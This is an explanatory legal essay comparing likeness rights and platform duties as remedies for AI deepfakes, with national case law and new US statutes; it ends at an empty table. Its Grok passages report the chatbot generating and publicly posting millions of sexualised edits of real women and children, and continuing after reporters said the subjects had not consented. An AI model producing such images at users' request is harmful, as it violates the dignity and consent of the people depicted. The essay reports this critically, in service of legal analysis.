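# Likeness rights and platform duties as legal tools against AI impersonation

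## What is synthetic impersonation, and what are the two legal responses?

Synthetic impersonation is the use of AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video to present a real person as saying or doing something they never said or did. It usually relies on a digital replica, a realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Replicas also have honest uses, as when an actor agrees to one so that a studio can dub a film into other languages. A replica becomes impersonation when it misrepresents what the person said, did or agreed to.

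Lawmakers have responded to synthetic impersonation in two main ways. The first is the likeness right, which lets people permit or forbid uses of their face, voice or other recognisable traits. They can license this right for money or enforce it in court. The second is the platform duty, which legally requires online services to remove, prevent or limit fakes, whether or not the victim sues.

### Four kinds of impersonation

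An intimate deepfake is a sexual or nude digital replica that someone shares without the depicted person's consent. The largest recent case began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, adding bikinis or changing their poses. Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts,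 or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, instead used a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65% of all the images, or just over three million, were sexualised. Its count included men and children, and its definition of "sexualised" included swimwear, which a statute written for nudity may not cover. Neither method could establish whether the person in a picture was real or had agreed to it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), an AI Forensics policy brief based on a separate collection of posts, found that 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else's post. This is some indirect evidence on consent, because it is what one would expect if users were mostly editing other people's photographs. The finding that there were millions of sexualised images is therefore solid, but it is only a plausible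 guess that millions were intimate deepfakes in the legal sense.

Scam advertisements use a trusted person's likeness to promote a fraud. In 2025 fraudsters ran ads on Facebook and Instagram in which a deepfake of Martin Wolf, the Financial Times's chief economics commentator, gave investment tips. Impersonation scams can also work without ads. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that US authorities have charged three people over a scheme that used deepfake voice and video to pose as company executives and lawyers.

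The best official figure for losses comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles public complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. The total includes scammers who only used a chatbot to write their messages, but omits victims who never realised that AI was involved. The FBI thinks there are many such victims, since reported losses to investment scams of all sorts exceeded $8 billion. The part of the total that is most clearly impersonation is small, a little over $5 million in reported losses to "distress" scams, in which callers can use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Businesses reported only about $30 million in losses to AI-assisted payment fraud in all of 2025, less than a quarter of what prosecutors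 attribute to the single scheme above. The two figures may cover different years, but the gap suggests that the complaint data miss many losses.

Internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained, described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, give a much larger figure of 15 billion scam ads shown on Meta's platforms each day. That figure includes scam ads that don't contain a replica.

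Cloned performances put a replica of a singer or actor into new work. In March 2026 Sony Music disclosed that it had asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 songs that, by its account, fraudsters had made with generative AI to pass as the work of its artists. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists' music for removal* reports that the targets include Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles. A year earlier the total was about 75,000, according to Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*. Dennis Kooker, a Sony executive, said the fakes follow demand, appearing when an artist is promoting a release. The total covers only Sony's own requests, not how many songs the services removed or how many people heard them, and Sony believes it has found only a fraction of the fakes. For scale, the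 French streaming service Deezer said in early 2026 that it was receiving over 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, though a track can be AI-generated without imitating anyone.

Political fakes attribute false words or acts to candidates and officials. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin in which a replica of Sharon Ní Bheoláin, a newsreader at the national broadcaster RTÉ, announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The video stayed up for almost 12 hours, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), and Meta removed the account after a newspaper contacted it. Osborne, in *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says*, reports almost 30,000 views. Connolly won the election,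 but her win is little evidence of how such a fake would affect a closer race.

Ad spending is the nearest thing to a measure of the scale of political fakes. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks campaign advertising, found $137 million of spending on 220 AI-generated political ads in the US up to 11 October 2026 (Raw Story, *'Want some crack?'*, 2026). *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026), published a few days earlier, gives a lower total and adds that many of the ads do not disclose the use of AI. The project counts AI-generated material of any kind, not only impersonation, and spending measures how widely a campaign showed an ad, not how many viewers it fooled. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that the vast majority come from Republican campaigns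 and show Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Some of those scenes are obvious exaggeration, and the $137 million total does not separate them from material such as counterfeit news bulletins.

### A right to refuse and a duty to act

Under a property right over a likeness, nobody may make a protected use without the holder's consent. The holder can sell that consent as a licence, with a price and conditions. If somebody makes such a use without a licence, the holder decides whether to sue and keeps any damages. The American right of publicity comes closest to this model and mainly covers commercial use. The continental European personality right is based on dignity, and a person usually cannot transfer it in full.

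All of this gives the holder control, but it also leaves the holder to find the fake, identify whoever is responsible, pay a lawyer and wait. A record company has staff to do this, but a teenager whose classmate has made a nude picture of her does not.

A platform duty falls on the service. The victim usually only has to report the fake, without knowing who made it, and a regulator often enforces the duty by investigating and fining. But the victim may get no money and cannot use the duty to bargain for a fee, and the regulator may not pursue the individual video. After the Connolly fake, Jeremy Godfrey of the Irish media regulator told a parliamentary committee that the regulator's role was to find out whether the platforms had acted appropriately, not to ask for a takedown. RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* adds that the regulator would pass its evaluation to the European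 Commission, which holds the enforcement power.

Likeness rights and platform duties can also work together. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the main European law on platforms, sets out how a service must handle illegal content but leaves it to other EU or national law to define what is illegal. A person who reports a fake therefore needs a law that the fake breaks, and has to explain the breach in the report. Karttunen's *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* describes Denmark's draft likeness right as an attempt to supply such a law. Once publishing a realistic imitation without consent is illegal, the person imitated can report it on that ground. In the US, the proposed NO FAKES Act would combine a likeness right and platform duties in one statute.

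### Who each tool can reach

A chain of people and companies links the software to the harm. A tool provider offers the software. A maker uses it to produce the fake. An uploader posts the fake or buys advertising space for it. A platform hosts it, recommends it and sometimes takes payment for showing it. An audience watches it, shares it and, in a scam, hands over money. The depicted person, whose face or voice the fake copies, often learns of it last.

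A likeness right belongs to the depicted person and can be enforced most directly against the maker and the uploader, if they can be found. It gives the audience no claim, so a reader who lost savings to a fake Martin Wolf has to turn to fraud law or the bank. Whether the right can also be enforced against the platform or the tool provider depends on how the legislature wrote it and on the immunities described below.

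A platform duty binds only the platform, so the maker of an impersonation can open another account. That is why Art O'Leary, head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, compared the work to "whack-a-mole". He said the commission spotted the Connolly video within minutes and that the relationship with Meta worked. Even so, the video stayed up for almost 12 hours.

AI tool providers have been the hardest group to fit into either legal response, because both responses developed around people who publish things. Providers' choices still matter. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated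 images, audio or video, even their own. Some platform laws now extend to these companies. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* explains that the Act covers a service if its users can share AI-generated material or interact around it, and that the regulator, Ofcom, treats a synthetic intimate image like a real one.

Grok is a difficult case because one company controls almost the whole chain. A user makes the request, but xAI provides the tool, owns the platform and runs the account that publishes the picture. According to a University of Oxford commentary, the image can therefore reach a potentially vast audience at once. The same company could also have stopped it at any of several points. X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January 2026 and tightened the rules again the following week. The European Commission announced an investigation on 26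 January. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a later test by reporters in which Grok kept producing such pictures even after they told it that the subjects had not consented.

### Takedown, safe harbours and immunity

Notice and takedown is a procedure in which a service must remove specified material after a valid complaint. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is the model for much later law. Under the act, a copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, and swears to having authority to act. The service promptly removes the copy and tells the uploader, who can formally object by sending a counter-notice. If the uploader objects, the service restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. A service that follows these steps and meets certain other conditions owes no damages for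 its users' infringement. This protection is called a safe harbour, and a service can lose it by ignoring a notice.

This procedure covers only copyright, which limits its use against impersonation. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, not the person in it, and nobody owns copyright in a face or a speaking voice as such. A cloned voice singing a new song may not copy any recording. Victims have sometimes used copyright notices when a fake reused a selfie or clip that they owned.

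For most other wrongs in the US, the starting point is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory deepfake, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site, and the site generally keeps its immunity even after the victim reports the fake. Unlike a safe harbour, this immunity does not require the site to do anything.

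Two limits on this immunity are especially important here. First, it does not block claims under intellectual property law, though federal appeals courts disagree on whether a state right of publicity counts. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has read the exception as limited to federal intellectual property. In 2021 the Third Circuit took the opposite view and let the television presenter Karen Hepp pursue Facebook over an ad that used her photograph. Section 230 may therefore block a likeness claim in Los Angeles that could proceed in Philadelphia. Second, Section 230 protects a service only for content that others provide, so a company whose own model generated the picture has a much weaker claim to immunity. Congress can also impose duties on platforms directly, as it did for intimate deepfakes with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

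The DSA falls between the two American models. A host in the EU is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly or lose that protection. Governments may not require a host to monitor everything its users post. Article 16 does require every host to offer a way to report content, and a sufficiently precise and well-explained report can give the host the knowledge that triggers its duty to act. Unlike under Section 230, a host that ignores such a report risks liability, and this applies to any illegal content, not just copyright infringement.

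### Other laws that already apply

Victims and prosecutors can already use other laws. Defamation law covers a fake that makes a false and damaging factual claim about someone, but cases are slow and a fake can humiliate a person without defaming them. Fraud law requires deception for gain, whether or not anyone's likeness is used. In 2026, prosecutors in New York secured a guilty plea from a man who had used thousands of AI-generated songs to collect streaming royalties, in what Music Week calls the first criminal case of its kind. EU data protection law treats an identifiable face or voice as personal data, so a person can object to its use and ask for erasure. Karttunen also lists Denmark's existing rules on identity theft and on the commercial use of personal images, and an EU directive on violence against women that covers intimate deepfakes. Some legal experts conclude that a new likeness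 right would add little and that governments would do better to enforce existing laws.

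## What rights over face and voice existed before AI?

Likeness rights long predate generative AI and grew out of two complaints that people still confuse. The first is that a stranger has exposed or degraded someone, and the second, usually made by famous people, is that a stranger has profited from their face without paying. American law came to deal with the two separately, while courts and legislatures in Germany, France, China and Japan have treated both as injuries to the person. England has no general right over one's own image.

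These differences matter in practice on five points: who holds the right, whether it covers the voice, whether the holder can sell it or leave it to heirs, whether it reaches non-commercial uses, and what a successful claimant gets. For example, a right limited to advertising does not help against a fake news bulletin, and a right limited to pictures does not help against a cloned voice on the telephone.

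### The United States: privacy, then publicity

In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in the Harvard Law Review article *The Right to Privacy* that judges should protect a "right to be let alone", chiefly against newspapers that pried into domestic life. New York's highest court refused to recognise such a right in 1902, in a suit by Abigail Roberson against a flour company that had put her portrait on some 25,000 posters. The next year the legislature passed a statute, now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, that forbids anyone to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. New York courts treated the wrong as an injury to feelings, so people could not sell the right to someone else.

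That rule caused trouble for Haelan Laboratories, a chewing gum company whose contracts with baseball players gave it the exclusive right, for a set term, to use their photographs to sell gum. Its rival Topps used photographs of some of the same players, in some cases after persuading them to sign with Topps as well. Topps argued that a player had only a right not to have his feelings hurt. Haelan's contracts, it said, were therefore just promises by the players not to sue Haelan, and Haelan could not enforce them against a competitor.

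In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), Judge Jerome Frank held for the Second Circuit majority that a person has, separately from privacy, a right in the publicity value of his photograph, and can grant it exclusively to someone else. He suggested calling it a "right of publicity". He reasoned that actors and ballplayers did not mind seeing their faces on buses and in magazines but did mind going unpaid, and that the right would usually earn them nothing unless they could bar other advertisers from using their pictures. Frank thought it immaterial whether anyone called this right property, since courts use that word only to mean that they will enforce a claim worth money. Later courts and legislatures gave the property label more weight than he did.

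Legal protection for voices came later than protection for faces. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her manager turned the agency down, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Several listeners thought they were hearing Midler. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The trial judge compared the defendants to thieves but found no law against imitating a voice.

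The Ninth Circuit's *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988) reversed that decision on narrow grounds. Copyright did not protect Midler's voice, because a voice is not a fixed work. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code protects a person's "voice", but it did not apply because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The court instead relied on judge-made common law, holding that a seller commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It expressly declined to say that every imitation in an advertisement would count. It valued what the agency took at the market price for Midler to sing the commercial herself. A jury later awarded her $400,000. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), company officials conceded at the trial that Hedwig had instructions to imitate her.

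Like Hedwig imitating Midler, a voice-cloning model produces new sound that resembles the original rather than replaying a recording. A statute that protects only the actual voice could therefore miss it, as section 3344 did in Midler's case. The common-law rule covers imitation, but it does not fit a caller who clones an unknown woman's voice to frighten her parents into sending money, because her voice is not famous and the caller is not advertising anything.

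Likeness rights in the US are mostly state law, and the states differ widely. California lets anyone, famous or not, sue under section 3344 for at least $750 plus the profits made from using their likeness, and it protects celebrities for 70 years after death. Indiana's statute covers gestures and mannerisms as well as faces and voices, and lasts for 100 years after death. New York had no right after death until 2021, when it created one lasting 40 years. Many states also keep the older privacy claim for appropriating someone's name or likeness, and in some of them it covers uses that bring a benefit other than money. The First Amendment protects much news, commentary and art from these claims.

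### Germany: one right with two parts

Germany passed its image statute, the Kunsturhebergesetz (KUG), in 1907, after two photographers secretly took pictures of Otto von Bismarck's body. Section 22 bars anyone from distributing or publicly displaying a person's picture without that person's consent, even if the person is not famous and the use is not commercial. For ten years after the person's death, the right to consent belongs to close relatives. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Kunsturhebergesetz* (2005) lists four exceptions in section 23: pictures from contemporary history, pictures in which people appear incidentally in a landscape, pictures of gatherings and processions, and pictures that serve a higher interest of art. Even under these exceptions, the publisher may not harm a legitimate interest of the person shown. A violation is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison,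 although lexmea's *Kunsturhebergesetz* notes that prosecutors act only if someone files a complaint.

German courts treat any recognisable portrayal of a person's outward appearance as a picture under section 22, however it was made, so even a drawing counts. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law, a German court found that a lookalike violates a star's image right if a considerable part of the public takes the lookalike for the star. The case concerned posters for a show based on Tina Turner's life, which the court allowed under the art exception. On this reasoning, section 22 should cover a convincing visual deepfake once somebody shares it, but it does not cover making one in private.

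Germany has no statute specifically for voice rights. Voice is protected under the general personality right, which the country's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), has recognised since 1954 and derives from the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. Scholars disagree about whether to apply section 22 to voices by analogy or rely on the general right alone, according to the intellectual property blog IPKat (2025).

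The main ruling on money concerned Marlene Dietrich, who died in 1992. The producer of a musical about her life let Fiat use her name and picture on a special edition of a Lancia car. He also printed a cosmetics advertisement for "the Marlene Look" in the programme and had mugs, watches and T-shirts made with her picture. Her daughter and sole heir sued. The lower court stopped most of these uses but refused compensation, reasoning in effect that personality rights after death protect only honour and respect, and that a dead person cannot suffer a loss that money can repair.

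The BGH's *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999) divided the personality right into two parts. A person cannot renounce, transfer or bequeath the part that protects dignity. The commercial part, which covers features such as picture, name and voice, passes to the heirs. They can claim damages without proving a severe violation, and can base the amount on their actual loss, the licence fee the user should have paid, or the user's profits. Only the living can claim money for injury to their dignity, and only for serious violations. Griese (2000), in *Federal Supreme Court Increases Protection of Posthumous Personality Rights in Advertising*, points out that the heirs of a public figure had never before won compensation of this kind.

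The court also set limits. Heirs may not exploit the likeness against the dead person's presumed wishes, and the producer remained free to advertise the musical itself with Dietrich's name and face. The judges left open whether a living person can transfer the commercial part. When the heirs of the actor Klaus Kinski later sought compensation from people who publicised an exhibition about him, the BGH weighed the competing interests and refused, according to IRIS Merlin. Enforcement was also slow. Dietrich's daughter's separate dispute over a 1993 Toshiba commercial ended only when the Constitutional Court ruled 13 years later, according to DW's *Lucrative Legacy*.

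### France: a right that ends at death

French judges protected people's images under the general law of civil liability long before any specific statute existed. *The Protection of the Image and Privacy in France* describes how a law of 17 July 1970 then put a right to privacy into Article 9 of the Civil Code. The article gives everyone the right to respect for private life and lets judges order whatever measures will stop an intrusion, in urgent cases through summary proceedings. It does not mention images, but in 1998 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, relied on it to hold that everyone may object to the reproduction of their image.

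The right belongs to everyone and does not depend on commercial use. A judge found that the dancer Brahim Zaibat had violated it by posting a selfie taken beside the politician Jean-Marie Le Pen, although nobody had sold anything. MAW Law's *Selfie, Privacy, and Freedom of Speech Collide in France* explains that the judge awarded Le Pen only one euro because the picture was neither degrading nor malicious, but banned Zaibat from republishing it, on penalty of 1,000 euros per breach.

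In October 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal applied Article 9 to a voice. The performer Grand Corps Malade had put 33 seconds of a journalist's radio interview into a song that mocked the journalist's remarks about singers' looks. The court awarded the journalist 10,000 euros in moral damages and ordered the companies behind the song to remove his voice from future releases. DDG's *When Grand Corps Malade Makes a Voice Sing… Without Permission* (2025) stresses the court's finding that it was enough for the voice to be identifiable to people close to the journalist and to followers of the controversy. It also stresses the finding that the song could have criticised him without the recording. Unlike Midler, the journalist did not have to show a famous voice or a product for sale. Because his case involved a real recording, it does not by itself settle how the law treats an imitation.

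French law lets people license uses of their image but not sell the right to it, according to Fabricc's *Droit a l'image des personnes* (2020), a University of Poitiers guide. Heirs do not inherit the right, which ends when its holder dies. CMS's *Validation de la commercialisation de compilations de chansons d'Henri Salvador* reports that the singer's widow lost a claim over his image for this reason. During the holder's life, the right has the same weight as freedom of expression, and judges must balance the two in each case.

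### England: no image right, only false endorsement

The law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in 2000 that the UK had no personality rights as such, and certainly none that survived death. English claimants have had to rely mainly on passing off, an action that traders developed against rivals who sold goods under a false name. A claimant must have goodwill, meaning a reputation that attracts customers, and must show that the defendant misled the public in a way that damaged that goodwill.

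A case brought by the Formula One driver Eddie Irvine extended that action to false endorsements. Talk Radio, later Talksport, had sent potential advertisers a photograph of him, altered so that the mobile phone in his hand became a radio bearing the station's name. Irvine won, and in 2003 the Court of Appeal raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement. The doctored photograph was thus unlawful in England well before deepfakes, but only because it misled potential customers about a famous man's business dealings.

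Rihanna (Robyn Rihanna Fenty) ran into the same limit when she sued Topshop over a T-shirt. Topshop had a licence from the photographer but not from her. The High Court in 2013 and the Court of Appeal in 2015 ruled in her favour, but both made clear that English law gives celebrities no general control over their image. She won because many buyers would think she had approved the shirt, since she had worked with Topshop before and the picture looked like official publicity for an album. A shop that made the lack of approval obvious would have had a much better defence.

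The law is even less certain for voices. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim failed to get an interim order against a Heinz baked beans commercial in which another actor imitated his voice, and the courts left open whether passing off could protect a voice. A private person whose face appears in an intimate deepfake has no goodwill for passing off to protect, so they need a different law.

### China and Japan: a personal right that can earn money

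China has the most detailed general code of the six countries. Book Four of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) deals entirely with personality rights, a choice that Wang and Xiong (2021), in *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code*, link to growing awareness of rights at a time of technological change. Article 1018 protects any external image by which others can identify a person. Article 1019 expressly forbids falsifying someone's image with information technology. It also forbids making, using or publishing a person's image without consent, so in principle a claimant need not wait until a fake spreads. Even a photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait cannot publish it without the sitter's consent, which closes the gap that Topshop's licence exposed in England.

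Article 1023 extends these rules to the voice, and a Chinese court has applied it to an AI-processed voice that listeners could recognise. Article 1020 permits reasonable uses for private study, teaching, unavoidable news reporting and some public purposes. Nobody can waive, transfer or inherit the right, but people can license the use of their likeness. After a person dies, their spouse, children and parents can sue over harm to the person's likeness. Remedies include urgent court orders and apologies. If a defendant refuses to apologise, the court can publish the judgment in the media at the defendant's expense.

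Japan has no statute on the right of publicity. Its Supreme Court defined the right in 2012, in a case brought by the singing duo Pink Lady. A women's magazine had used 14 old photographs of them, without consent, in a three-page article about losing weight with their dance moves. According to a translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the court reasoned that a person's name and portrait symbolise their personality, so the right to exploit the "customer appeal" of a name or portrait derives from the personality right. But a user infringes the right only if the sole purpose is to exploit that appeal, typically by selling the picture itself, putting it on merchandise or using it in advertising. The duo lost because the photographs served to illustrate the diet and jog readers' memories.

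Justice Kanetsuki, who agreed with the result, defended the narrow test because most journalism is commercial, and magazines could hardly report on celebrities if every profitable use of a famous face were unlawful. He added that "sole" should not be taken too literally, since an article can be a mere pretext for a large photograph. He also cited a 2004 decision in which the court rejected racehorse owners' claims to publicity rights in their horses' names. A right based on personality does not cover a horse's name, whereas a right that protected commercial value for its own sake might have.

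No Japanese court has yet ruled on whether the right covers a voice. A justice ministry panel concluded in August 2026 that it does, because a voice is also a symbol of the personality. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026), the panel would apply the right to an AI song that only resembles a singer's voice and style, and even to a post made out of curiosity if it seeks followers or views and harms the performer's business. The ministry wants lawyers and companies to use the panel's report as guidance, but it does not bind judges.

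| | Who can claim | Voice | Sale and inheritance | Non-commercial uses | What a winner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually anyone, though fame raises the value | Depends on the state | Often both | Mostly outside the right | Market fee or profits, sometimes a fixed minimum, and an injunction |
| Germany | Anyone | Yes, under the general personality right | Commercial part passes to heirs; sale during life unsettled | Yes | Injunction; loss, licence fee or profits; money for serious injury to dignity |
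| France | Anyone | Yes | Neither, but licences are valid | Yes | Orders to stop, and damages that can be very small |
| England | People with commercial goodwill | Unsettled | No image right to sell or inherit | No | Injunction, and damages such as a lost endorsement fee |
| China | Anyone | Yes, by statute | Neither, but licences are valid and relatives can sue | Yes | Orders to stop, apology, published judgment, damages |
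| Japan | People whose image attracts customers; others use portrait or privacy claims | No ruling yet | No inheritance as of 2011; transfer debated | Only under portrait or privacy claims | Injunction, compensation, collection of infringing goods |

### Is a likeness property or part of the person?

The case for treating face and voice as property begins with Frank's point about exclusivity. A singer who can only promise not to sue has little to offer a company that wants to be the only one using her voice. If she can grant a right that binds everyone else, she can sell that exclusivity, and the buyer has a reason to pursue infringers. Property also gives courts a simple way to set damages. Midler did not have to prove distress, because the agency had taken something with a market price.

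In the Dietrich case, the BGH observed that an order to stop is little use to heirs when the advertising campaign has finished before they hear of it. It also thought it unfair for the value an actress had built up over her career to go to whichever stranger exploited it first. Some scholars had objected that a marketable right would turn the personality into a commodity. The court took this concern seriously but answered that a right to damages protects the personality better than a right only to object.

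Damages based on market price protect people in proportion to their fame. If a court awarded a teenager in an intimate deepfake the usual fee for her picture, she would get almost nothing. She needs the deepfake removed and perhaps money for her distress, and a right grounded in dignity can provide both, whatever the market value of her face. Such a right also covers uses that make no profit, as in Le Pen's case. But awards can be tiny, and one euro will not deter an advertiser, so Germany's combination of the two kinds of damages is attractive.

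Dignity also limits what people can sign away. The BGH held that nobody can give up the right to their own picture completely and finally, because that would contradict human dignity and self-determination. Jennifer Rothman's *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012) makes a similar argument about American law, challenging the assumption that the right of publicity should be freely transferable. Rothman's *Identity-Holder* explains that a transfer separates the "identity-holder", whose face it is, from the "publicity-holder", who controls the face. A record company or studio could then use a person's likeness in ways the person hates, or stop the person from using it.

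*Haelan* itself illustrates Rothman's worry. Two gum companies litigated over the use of ballplayers' likenesses, with no player as a party, and the court held that a player's later consent could not defeat the company that had signed him first. Creditors can also take property. In 2006 Fred Goldman, who held a large unpaid civil judgment against O. J. Simpson over the killing of Goldman's son, asked a California court to give him Simpson's right of publicity. The judge refused, but the request follows naturally from treating a likeness like any other asset. Digital replicas make losing control of a likeness more serious, because a buyer in 1953 got the use of photographs, while a buyer today could generate performances that the person never gave.

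Defenders of transfers reply that a ban would hurt the people it is meant to protect. Frank's ballplayers wanted to sell, and without exclusive grants they would usually have earned nothing. The BGH similarly reasoned that the law should supply workable rules for people who wish to market their personality, and should intervene where a higher principle demands it. *Image Right and Copyright Law in Europe* suggests copyright as a model for a commercial image right, since copyright already combines economic and personal interests.

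This reply justifies exclusive licences but not permanent sales. Haelan's contracts ran for a fixed term, after which a player could sign with someone else. French and Chinese celebrities license their images although neither country lets them transfer the right itself, so a market in likenesses evidently does not need outright transfer. A licence can still be as oppressive as a sale if it is long and broad enough, but China's code offers practical protections. Courts must read a disputed clause on the use of an image in favour of the person depicted. Either side may end a licence with no clear term at any time, on reasonable notice, and the person depicted may end even a fixed-term licence for good cause, though they may owe compensation. Companies will presumably pay somewhat less for a right that can end early, which seems a fair exchange for letting people keep control of their own faces.

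Both theories are harder to apply to the dead. A dead singer cannot lose control over her life, so the dignity argument weakens with time, and she cannot benefit from licence fees. Rothman, in *Postmortem Publicity Rights at the Property-Personality Divide*, concludes that rights after death are best understood as distinct from the right of the living. Existing law supports this view to some extent. In Germany, the heirs' commercial claim lasts only as long as the law protects the dead person's dignity, with ten years as the guide. Indiana protects the estate for 100 years, by which time almost everyone who knew the person will have died.

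## What do the new likeness statutes add?

Bette Midler could not use California's likeness statute because the voice in the Ford commercial belonged to an imitator, Ula Hedwig. Several US states have now closed part of that gap by treating a convincing imitation as a use of the person imitated. The laws differ in whom they are meant to protect. Tennessee wrote its law with musicians in mind, California and New York concentrated on performers' contracts and dead celebrities, and Illinois adapted a general publicity statute. Denmark's government has proposed a right for everyone, famous or not, but it was still a bill in October 2026.

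### Tennessee

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) took effect on 1 July 2024. It amends a 1984 statute that protected names, photographs and likenesses, mainly against unlicensed advertising. The amendment adds the voice, defined as a sound readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether real or simulated. This definition does not depend on the technology, so it can also cover a human impressionist, and Hedwig's performance would have counted as Midler's voice.

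The older statute already made people liable for knowingly using someone's identity to advertise or sell. The ELVIS Act extends liability to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it, even if they sell nothing. A fan who uploads a cloned song for free can therefore be liable in the same way as a fraudster who collects royalties.

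The act also covers tool providers, which likeness law had barely touched before. A company is liable if it distributes software or a service whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. A website that offers ready-made voice models of named singers fits this description well. The word "primary" probably excludes a general chatbot that can also edit photographs, such as Grok, since people mostly use it for other things.

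Both an artist and a record company with an exclusive contract to record that artist can sue under the act. This helps musicians who cannot pursue fakes themselves, but it also takes some control over the voice away from the artist. If a label and its singer disagree about a fan's AI cover, either can sue.

### California

California's two statutes took effect on 1 January 2025, after the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, in which studios' use of digital replicas was a main dispute. AB 2602 regulates contracts. Suppose a studio hires a background actor for one day, scans her body and has her sign a contract that lets it use the scan in any later production. That clause is unenforceable for new performances if the replica would replace work she would otherwise have done in person, the contract gives no reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented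 her in the way the statute requires.

Because all three conditions must hold, AB 2602 protects people with little bargaining power and leaves most others bound by the contracts they sign. A star is bound by even a vague clause if a lawyer negotiated it for the star and the commercial terms were set out clearly in a document the star signed. The law doesn't provide damages. It removes the studio's defence that the actor agreed, but she has to sue under another law.

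Before AB 1836, California's protection for dead celebrities exempted films, songs, books and similar works, so heirs could stop an unauthorized T-shirt more easily than a new film that digitally recreated their father. The amendment removes that exemption for digital replicas in films and sound recordings. Heirs can now claim at least $10,000 from anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without consent, compared with the statute's general minimum of $750.

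Oddly, a dead singer's heirs have a clear statutory claim against an AI song in her voice, while a living singer in California still has to argue that section 3344 covers a simulated voice or rely on the common-law rule from Midler's case. SB 683, in force since January 2026, does help living claimants by letting a court order a defendant to stop an unauthorised commercial use, generally within two business days.

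### New York and Illinois

New York has added its protections piece by piece. Its 2021 law on dead performers covers replicas in scripted films and live musical shows. A producer could originally avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer that the use was unauthorised. A December 2025 amendment rewrote that part of the law to focus on the consent of heirs or executors. A separate contract law, in force since January 2025, closely follows California's AB 2602. The Fashion Workers Act, which took effect in June 2025, requires modelling agencies to get a model's separate written consent to a digital replica, and that consent must cover the replica's purpose, pay and duration.

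New York's law on "synthetic performers" in advertising has little to do with impersonation. Since June 2026, it has required advertisers to disclose when they know an advertisement contains such a performer, defined as an AI-made figure that seems human but is not recognisable as any real person. An advertisement with a replica of a real actress falls under the older consent rules instead. The state, not the viewer, collects the penalty for failing to disclose a synthetic performer.

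Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act, which had dealt with commercial uses of a person's identity, with effect from January 2025. The act now also forbids anyone to distribute a recording or video to the public with actual knowledge that it contains an unauthorised digital replica, whether or not money is involved. Anyone who materially contributes to or facilitates a violation after learning of it is liable too, whereas in Tennessee liability for a tool depends on its main purpose.

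This rule helps a victim against a host that ignores a detailed complaint, but Section 230 may still block the claim, depending on how the court classifies a right of publicity. The rule is less useful against a tool provider, because a company that answers thousands of requests an hour rarely has actual knowledge of any one of them.

| | What it covers | Who is liable | Mental element | Remedy | Main exceptions |
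|---|---|---|---|---|---|
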